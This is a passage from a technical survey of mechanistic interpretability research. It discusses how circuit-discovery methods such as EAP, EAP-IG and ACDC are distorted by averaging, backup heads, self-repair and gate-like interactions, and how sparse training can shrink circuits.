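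The circuits fail to reproduce some of the model's errors because they leave out components that those errors depend on. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads, at particular token positions, to add back to the manual IOI circuit. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a fresh test set, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. In "gave a bone to", the word "bone" can alter what the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads, which then copy the wrong name. When the researchers replaced only this information with its value for "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. A search that scores circuits by average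 performance would probably leave out these heads, although they help decide the answer on particular prompts.

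## What averaging over examples and positions does to a circuit

EAP, EAP-IG and most related methods reduce many separate estimates for each edge to one number before they choose a circuit. On each prompt $x$ in the dataset $D$, they add up the edge's scores at all token positions $t$. They then take the mean over prompts:

$$S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_t s_t(e;x).$$

Averaging over examples and positions works well if the model solves every prompt in the same way and each edge does the same job wherever it is active. Otherwise, edges that matter can get low total scores, and the circuit can combine routes that the model never uses on the same prompt.

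### Adding up scores over token positions

Suppose edge A scores +1 at one position, where it helps the model answer correctly, and −1 at another, where it does harm. Its total is 0, so a search that ranks edges by their totals will drop it. Edge B scores only +0.1 at each of 15 positions, but its total of 1.5 ranks it above edge C, which scores +1.2 at a single position.

| Edge | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
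|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each way of combining the scores puts a different edge first.

If the estimates are right, a total of 0 means that patching A at both positions causes two changes that offset each other, so a circuit that must keep or drop A as a whole can drop it without loss. But the circuit then omits two real contributions, which may no longer offset each other once other edges are patched too. Cancellation between prompts is more serious. If A scores +1 on one prompt and −1 on another, its average is also 0, yet patching it would change the output on both.

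*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems with EAP scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions, instead of adding their absolute values, replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, or about 55 of 325. Applying the same rule to different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%, so sampling explains little of the difference. The paper also compared ranking edges by the sum of absolute scores with ranking them by the largest absolute score, to see how many edges rank highly through small effects at many positions. Switching between these rankings changed 17.5% of the top 1%, against 3.6% between subsets.

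### Scoring each position separately

The paper's alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), works on a graph with separate nodes for each token position. Most edges stay within one position, and the usual EAP formula can score them. To cover attention, PEAP adds edges between positions. A head at position $i$ has three edges for each position $j$ up to $i$: one for the value at $j$, one for the key at $j$, and one for the query at $i$ when matched against that key.

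To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces that one item with its corrupted version, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient:

$$s = (z^*_i - z_i)^\top\, \nabla_{z_i} L,$$

where $z_i$ is the head's normal output at position $i$ and $z^*_i$ is the recomputed one. For a value edge, the change is $A_{ij} W_O (v'_j - v_j)$, where $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$ and $v'_j$ its corrupted version. The edge therefore scores close to zero if the head pays no attention to $j$. Changing a key or query alters the attention weights themselves, and since the weights sum to 1, more weight on $j$ means less on other positions. PEAP calculates this shift exactly and uses a linear estimate only for what happens after the head.

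Averaging these scores over prompts requires token positions that correspond from one prompt to the next. They do when all prompts have the same number of tokens in the same roles, but few realistic datasets are that regular. For other datasets, PEAP uses a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans in a fixed order. For example, the Subject span could be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of all the token-level scores between them, averaged over prompts. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers convert each span-level edge back into the corresponding token-level edges.

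Scores can still cancel within a span, so the choice of spans matters. A language model wrote some of the schemas. For Greater-Than, it first put all four digits of the starting year into one span, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful than those from a human-made schema. When the researchers also gave it information about which tokens most affected the output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-made schema did, and the difference in faithfulness disappeared.

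The tests covered Greater-Than and IOI in GPT-2 small, and IOI and a gender-bias task in Llama 3 8B. In all four cases, position-aware circuits needed far fewer edges than position-blind ones to reach high agreement with the model's answers, and on Greater-Than they needed orders of magnitude fewer. Part of the saving is built into the comparison, because a position-blind circuit that keeps an edge has to keep it at every position. Those extra copies are still surplus edges, and PEAP can remove them.

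The spans in a schema must come in the same order in every prompt, which is a limitation for IOI. If the labels are "recipient" and "giver", sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary" cannot share a schema.

### Pooling prompts that use different edges

Even when positions are perfectly aligned, averaging can combine different mechanisms. For example, edges A1 and A2 might score 1 on 100 prompts while all other edges score 0, and B1 and B2 might be the only edges that score 1 on another 100. All four edges then average 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps them all. The pooled circuit works on every prompt, but two of its four edges have no effect on any given prompt. A search for edges to delete would find none, because each is essential to half the dataset.

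Changing the proportions changes the circuit. With 180 prompts of the first kind and 20 of the second, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, and the same threshold drops B1 and B2. The circuit then works on 90% of the prompts and fails on the rest.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created such a situation by mixing IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and kept 5% of the edges each time.

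| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The mixed circuit is as faithful on each task as the circuit for that task alone, so its faithfulness can't be used to tell that it covers two tasks. Of its edges, 27% are in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence-completion circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit has only about two thirds of the IOI circuit's edges, yet it is equally faithful on IOI. Roughly a third of the IOI circuit's edges were therefore probably unnecessary at this level of faithfulness, unless the sequence-completion edges made up for their loss.

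Rai and colleagues tested ten two-task mixtures with EAP-IG across three models, and every resulting circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. EAP's results were less consistent. One EAP circuit, from a mixture of addition and another task on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the other task.

### How much edge scores vary between prompts

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a dataset contains two mechanisms, but large variation in an edge's score from prompt to prompt could be a sign that it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, while with EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean. EAP's scores had smaller standard deviations, but their means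 were lower by a larger factor.

The exact effects contain no estimation error, so their variation reflects real differences between prompts. It need not reflect different mechanisms. An edge might help on every prompt, but more on some than on others. Or it might have an effect of 1 on a share $p$ of the prompts and none on the rest, in which case the ratio of standard deviation to mean is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

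That gives 0.5 when the model uses the edge on 80% of prompts and 1 when it uses the edge on half of them. The ratio alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

An average over a limited number of prompts has sampling noise. For $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if $\sigma$ is half the mean, and 10% if $\sigma$ equals the mean. Two edges near the cut-off whose true averages differ by less than this can easily be ranked in the wrong order. Using more prompts reduces the sampling noise, but not the gradient method's systematic errors or the real differences between prompts.

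Méloux and colleagues then looked at whole circuits by resampling each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeating the search each time. Across three tasks and three models, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap (intersection over union, IoU) of only 0.561. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8.

The figure of 0.561 is hard to interpret because many of the circuits worked badly and some were tiny. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. In one standard configuration, the EAP-IG circuits for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had between 7 and 25 edges. At that size, a few borderline edges can change the overlap a lot. For example, two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have an overlap of only 0.67.

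Newly generated datasets (0.790) and reworded prompts (0.799) gave more similar circuits than resamples of one dataset did. This is also odd, because a new dataset of the same size should bring at least as much sampling noise as a resample. Méloux and colleagues take the result as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes in wording even though individual edges fluctuate, but something else, such as the number of distinct prompts, may account for part of the gap.

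### Do variants of a task share a circuit?

Any comparison between circuits for different kinds of prompt therefore needs a noise baseline. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of names. On GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared circuits for variants that differed in one respect. Mean overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change.

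Noise could account for some of these low overlaps, since circuits from two separate halves of a single variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. In 5 of the 21 combinations of task, model and change, the mean overlap between different variants was at least that high. The baseline is rough because it is a single number and half a dataset gives noisier scores than a whole one. Still, an overlap of 0.6 is no evidence of a second mechanism. The lowest overlap, 0.30, probably reflects more than noise. It comes from GPT-2 small when IOI sentences use "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of ordinary names.

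Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that circuits work differently either. On Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for addition questions in words had an overlap of 0.35, but each did almost as well as the other, or better, on the other's prompts.

Rai and colleagues test this kind of transfer directly. They take the circuit $C_i$ for variant $i$, run it on the prompts $D_j$ of variant $j$, and calculate how far it falls short of variant $j$'s own circuit:

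$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

The transfer fails if this shortfall exceeds a noise floor, estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

Failure to transfer in one direction is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the circuit that failed may just be a poor one. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects had a faithfulness of 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuit for lists of five scored 1.15 on the same prompts. The three-object circuit fell 51 points short on lists of five. The pair counts as a one-way transfer, but the failure is stronger evidence that the three-object circuit is poor than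 that Qwen handles longer lists differently.

Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven two-way failures as evidence of distinct mechanisms. Three come from changing names to letters in IOI, one in each model. Another is between two harder versions of IOI on Llama. The other three involve entity binding with lists of eight, where the circuit for the last object does not transfer to or from the circuit for an earlier one. In GPT-2 small, changing names to letters caused shortfalls of 27.0 and 12.7 points, with a floor of 4.0. In three of the seven pairs, however, the smaller shortfall exceeded the floor by two points or less. The floor also leaves out noise from the choice of discovery prompts, though it covers noise from the choice of test prompts.

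Their proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before averaging any scores, then finds a circuit for each group. One version groups them by edge scores. For each prompt, it marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score and compresses those marks to 20 numbers. It then clusters prompts with similar numbers.

Clustering a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Each group's circuit was faithful on its own task but had close to zero faithfulness on almost all prompts from the other. Random groups gave circuits that worked on both. Within single tasks, on the seven pairs with two-way failures, clustering put between 87% and 100% of the prompts into groups dominated by one variant, against 50% by chance. But the researchers had told the algorithm how many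 groups to find, and the groups' circuits clearly specialised in different variants in only four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. It can find sharp boundaries between mechanisms, but there is little evidence yet that it can find subtle ones.

### Circuits for single prompts

Finding a separate circuit for each prompt avoids mixing prompts but loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. Wu and Barez (2026) found in *Query Circuits* that this loss is substantial. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits for individual IOI sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit from averaged scores recovered about 65% over the dataset.

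The usual faithfulness score can also take extreme values on single prompts, because its denominator can be tiny. On one marketing question, the model's clean and corrupted scores were −0.04 and −0.16, and a circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of 2.15. Wu and Barez use a version that penalises deviation in either direction and cannot leave the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{circuit}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\, 1\right).$$

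The marketing circuit scores 0 on this measure.

One method for finding better circuits generates nine paraphrases of a question, derives one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, and keeps whichever works best on the original. It was tested with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total, reached an average score of 0.6, while plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the edge scores over the ten versions did not help, perhaps because it weakened edges that mattered only for the original wording.

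So a compact circuit for one question can exist even when the standard search returns half the model. But Wu and Barez choose the best of ten circuits using the same score they report, which favours lucky matches. They offer some evidence that luck is not the whole explanation. For one IOI sentence, the 500-edge circuits they compared all shared 66 edges, far more than random selection would give. They also switched off gender-related features found in the circuits for 32 prompts where GPT-2 small was strongly biased towards the stereotypical pronoun. The bias started at 0.542 and fell by an average of 0.063 when they switched off features from each prompt's best circuit, compared with 0.011 for features from the worst.

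Single-prompt circuits can also show which prompts belong together. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for whichever of 3,000 IOI prompts each model answered correctly. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, each with both orders of the names. The method works backwards from the answer. For each attention head it reaches, it looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would drop the head's attention to a particular token below a threshold. A signal is the part of a component's output that lies along one direction the head responds to.

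The circuits fell into groups that differed between models. In GPT-2 small, they split cleanly by name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, they separated only weakly by name order. The clustering algorithm was not given the template each prompt came from, so random noise is unlikely to have produced groups that match the templates this well. When Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment in four languages with mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

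The families were most distinct when the comparison included signals as well as edges. In GPT-2 small, Name Mover Head 9.9 belongs to the circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each. If the recipient's name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that the automated interpretation describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 responds to that signal. If the name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive.

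Rai and colleagues got less clear-cut results when they tested whether circuits transfer between the same two name orders in GPT-2 small. The circuit for sentences with the recipient second fell only 4 points short on the other order, which they counted as a successful transfer. The circuit for the other order fell 33 points short when tested on sentences with the recipient second. So one circuit of about 1,600 edges can work reasonably well for both name orders, even though the signals that pass along its edges differ.

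## Backup paths and distributed computation inside the model

Some surplus edges come from rough scores or from averaging over different prompts, and a better search could remove them. Other redundancy is in the model itself, which may have two routes to the same answer or components that partly cancel each other out. Testing one edge at a time then gives a misleading picture of which edges matter, even if each test is exact.

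### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case is the Backup Name Mover Heads, which let GPT-2 small keep performing IOI when its Name Mover Heads are removed. Wang and colleagues identified them by knocking out the Name Mover Heads and picking the eight other heads that then had the strongest direct effect on the output. In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resemble Name Mover Heads. Of the rest, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

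Models can develop backups without dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it cannot depend too heavily on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, and it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

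Researchers measured the importance of whole layers in two ways on factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and all later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although it should usually be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information.

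The later layers were compensating for the loss. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added more to the answer than before. The late MLPs normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. After an ablation in an early layer, later attention layers did more of the compensating, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs.

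The MLP response is different from a true backup. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the attention layer removes both the 1 and the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That drop is 70% smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though no other component has taken over its work. The model gains a second route to the answer, and the edges on the first route become replaceable, only when another component does take over.

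Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, measuring each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though ablating them still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling then magnifies what remains. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that normally oppose the head.

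Self-repair makes important components look unimportant in any search that ablates them one at a time. McGrath and colleagues found this effect while trying to automate such a search. They note that the repair is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal of a component's importance.

### Are backup heads dormant until something fails?

Since backups matter most after a failure, one way to find them is to cause the failure first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set $S$ of heads that a researcher already considers important. They measure the effect of ablating each other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows:

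$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right).$$

Here $z_M$ denotes the logits after ablating the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability.

On IOI, they tested how well the score identifies the eight documented backup heads among 141 candidates, with the three Name Mover Heads as $S$. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

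| Score | When the model is measured | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | After removing the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Before and after | 0.941 |

The score depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40. Even the best ranking had false positives near the top, since its average precision was only 0.557.

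Removing the Name Movers cut the margin between the two names from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response sustains the behaviour. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

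The evidence for other heads is weaker. The growth score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also needs a researcher to supply the first set of heads, so it can complete a circuit but not find one on its own.

Two results suggest that the backup heads are active all along, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until a failure. Their contribution in the intact model is 0.57, already a third of the later figure, and their response grew in steps as the researchers removed more Name Movers.

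Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for this view. Their task asks a model to judge a statement as true or false, and each statement $x$ has a partner $x'$ with the opposite answer. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they first found a core of one or two neurons that accounts for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they set its activation to a blend of its values on the two statements:

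$$a(\lambda) = \tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\, a(x) + \tfrac{1-\lambda}{2}\, a(x').$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the model runs normally, at $\lambda = 0$ the core carries no information about the answer, and at $\lambda = -1$ it signals the opposite answer. For each later component $r$, they then measured its contribution $E_r$ to the correct verdict. A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat as $\lambda$ falls and then rise. They found roughly straight lines instead:

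$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and found that 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component helped more as the core helped less. They call these components counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ predicted those at two others with a median error of 9% of the component's range.

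For example, a counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes $-1.5$ in the normal model and $+0.5$ at $\lambda = 0$. The component follows the same rule throughout, but comparing only these two states makes it look like a backup that switched on. Ordinary ablation makes such comparisons even harder, because replacing a neuron's activation with zero or an average corresponds to a different $\lambda$ on each prompt. Studies that use different ablations can therefore measure different amounts of self-repair in the same component.

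Other results suggest that these slopes come from the models rather than the experiment. Components whose input weights align with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

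Counterweights may not be such a large majority in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Their test is also stronger evidence against a sharp switch than against a gentle curve. A head that is always active can still be a backup if it can supply the name when the Name Movers fail. Whichever description is right, scores from the intact model alone don't measure most of what these heads can do.

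### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The same difficulty can arise wherever several components send information to one receiver. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe ADDER gates alongside AND and OR gates. The receiver needs all its senders in an AND gate and only one of them in an OR gate. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes part of the effect, so removing one reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

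They give an example of each from IOI in GPT-2 small, with two edges into the same receiver. The numbers measure the receiver's effect on the output, in KL divergence, when it keeps one edge or both. With neither edge, the effect is zero. The last column is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single-edge effects.

| Gate | First edge only | Second edge only | Both edges | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
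| AND | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.03 |

ADDER gates respond to both noising and denoising of a single sender, while AND gates respond only to noising and OR gates only to denoising. Most discovery methods use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates.

A made-up example shows what each method does with an OR gate. Two backup senders, $a$ and $b$, feed a receiver whose output is

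$$y = \min(1, a + b).$$

Both senders, and therefore $y$, are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

ACDC tests $a$ first. Without it, $y = \min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, which is unchanged, so ACDC permanently deletes the edge. It then tests $b$. Removing $b$ as well drops $y$ to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. If it tested the edges in the other order, it would keep $a$ instead.

EAP uses the gradient on the clean input, where $a + b = 2$. The output levels off well below that value, so the gradient is zero and both edges score zero. EAP drops both, and the circuit fails.

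EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the clean input. If both senders rise together from 0 to 1, with $a = b = t$, their sum is $2t$. The gradient is 1 until the sum reaches 1 at $t = 0.5$, and 0 after that, so each edge scores the average, 0.5. With the usual five steps, the gradient is 1 at $t = 0.2$ and $0.4$ and 0 at the other three points, so each edge would score 0.4.

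Denoising starts from $a = b = 0$. Restoring either sender brings $y$ back to 1, so each is sufficient by itself.

The next table compares this OR gate with simple versions of the other two gates, under the same clean and corrupted inputs.

| Test | OR: $\min(1, a+b)$ | ADDER: $(a+b)/2$ | AND: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of noising one sender | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| EAP score of each edge | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
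| EAP-IG score of each edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of denoising one sender | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edges that ACDC keeps | One | Both | Both |

EAP-IG finds both edges in all three gates but gives them the same score each time, so a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone whether one of the edges is replaceable. Noising and denoising together can distinguish all three cases.

EAP-IG does better in the example than in GPT-2 small, where it was barely better than chance at finding the backup heads. One likely reason is that EAP-IG multiplies the gradient by the change in the sender's output. In the example, both senders' outputs change as much as they can between the two inputs. The output of a backup head that writes little until the Name Movers fail changes much less, so the head's score stays low even if the average gradient is large.

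### Combining noising and denoising

Chen, Zhu and colleagues run each search in both directions. Edges that only the noising search keeps are labelled AND, edges that only the denoising search keeps are labelled OR, and edges in both circuits are labelled ADDER. They also build a combined circuit. For ACDC, they add up the changes in KL divergence from the two directions before comparing the total with the threshold. For EAP, they add the gradients on the clean and corrupted inputs:

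$$s_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \left[\nabla_v L(x) + \nabla_v L(x')\right].$$

In the OR example, the gradient is zero on the clean input but not on the corrupted one, so the combined score recovers both edges. The combined version of Edge Pruning learns a separate set of masks for each direction and averages the two sets. The combined search takes at most about twice as long as the original.

To test completeness, they removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and measured how accurately the rest of the model still did IOI. Lower accuracy means that the circuit had captured more of what the model can use. These are the results for circuits of 1,000 edges:

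| Method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Denoising alone brings most of the improvement, but it misses parts of AND gates, so its circuits are less faithful when they run alone. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly more faithful. This fits the example, in which EAP misses both edges of an OR gate.

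The three kinds of edge also seem to have different roles in the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. For example, Induction Heads need input from both Duplicate Token Heads and Previous Token Heads. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, as when several Induction Heads feed one S-Inhibition Head, and they usually connect nearby layers. ADDER gates often combine early and late layers and have the largest effect on the output. AND and OR gates have smaller effects of similar size.

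The measured proportions are less informative because they depend on the search method. An ACDC circuit of 100 edges for IOI split almost evenly into groups of 28, 35 and 37. EAP found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning found few AND or OR edges and many ADDER edges. All three methods searched GPT-2 small on the same task, so these figures don't simply measure the proportions of gates in the model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning favours edges with large individual effects, while an AND or OR gate divides its effect among several edges.

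The proportions also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If noising keeps 100 edges and denoising keeps 60, at least 40 edges will count as AND regardless of their function. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore use circuits of about equal size. But if the sizes are exactly equal, each circuit has the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the method must find as many AND edges as OR edges. Similar counts of AND and OR edges are therefore partly a result of the method.

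### Can every circuit be broken down into these gates?

The paper's introduction states that any circuit decomposes into AND, OR and ADDER gates. An earlier version derives this from the definition of the gates, but that definition names three patterns without ruling out others. The later version acknowledges that other gates, such as XOR, may exist, but says that the three labels cover every edge in the noising and denoising circuits. This is true because each of those edges is in one circuit or both, but it doesn't show that each label describes how the edge works.

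An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two senders is on. In the clean run both senders are on, so the output is 0, and noising either one changes it to 1. In the corrupted run both are off, so the output is again 0, and denoising either one changes it to 1. The noising and denoising searches therefore each keep both edges, and the method labels them ADDER. But switching both senders off at once leaves the XOR gate's output unchanged, whereas it would change the output of an ADDER gate.

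Edge scores that noise or denoise one sender at a time would miss all three edges of a gate that needs any two of three senders. Noising one sender leaves two, which keep the output on, while denoising one gives only one, which is too few to turn it on. ACDC would delete the first edge it tests and keep the other two, which by then act as an AND gate. In Boolean logic, the original gate is equivalent to ($a$ and $b$) or ($a$ and $c$) or ($b$ and $c$), but that formula needs intermediate steps, and a graph with three edges into one receiver has no separate nodes for them.

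Real components also produce intermediate cases. Suppose either sender alone gives an effect of 0.4 and both together give 0.5. Noising one sender then lowers the effect by 0.1, and denoising one raises it by 0.4. The same pair counts as an OR gate with a threshold of 0.2 and as an ADDER gate with a threshold of 0.05. The interaction, here −0.3, is more informative than either label. It is positive when the senders depend on each other, negative when they can replace each other, and zero when their effects simply add up.

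The gates are therefore best treated as names for how edges respond to two tests. They are still useful, because OR-like interactions are one reason a model can have two nearly disjoint circuits for the same task. But neither version of the paper proves that three gates are enough for a transformer, and the earlier version's analysis assumes that the receiver connects directly to the output. If more gates lie between the receiver and the output, an edge's effect on the output reflects all of them.

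### Does dense training spread the computation out?

Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because many behaviours rely on redundant pathways. Ordinary training may encourage this redundancy, because it rewards accurate predictions but not the use of few connections, and so puts little pressure on a model to concentrate a task in one place. Researchers could test this explanation by penalising connections and checking whether smaller circuits appear.

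Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, do this with models that have already finished their main training. They add a gate to every link between two token positions in an attention head. The gate between positions $i$ and $j$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, provided that the model's prediction loss stays below a limit $\tau$:

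$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The pressure to close gates automatically rises while the loss is below the limit and falls when it is above. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

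| Model | Original loss | Target loss after sparse training | Attention links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. A loss increase of 0.02 lowers the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 lowers it by about 4%. The sparse OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In GPT-2 small, which the researchers trained on texts of 64 tokens, an average head kept fewer than ten links per text.

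Draye and colleagues then ranked components by the effect of patching each one and counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the logit difference. To copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 small needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all the tasks and both models, sparse training reduced the number of heads in a circuit by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and the number of edges by a factor of 5.4 to 97.

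The reduction in edges is less impressive than it sounds, because sparse training removes more than 99% of these edges by design, and a circuit built from them would almost certainly shrink. The edges link token positions within attention heads, whereas ACDC and EAP look for edges between components. The number of heads is better evidence, because the sparse model still has all its heads and could have used as many as before. However, the original model may need fewer than 61 heads, since a method based on single patches ranks backups and other interacting heads poorly, and a better search might find a smaller set.

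OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead makes the weights sparse from the start of training. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. On simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The performance penalty is far larger than for sparse attention. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of equal ability, and OpenAI's researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

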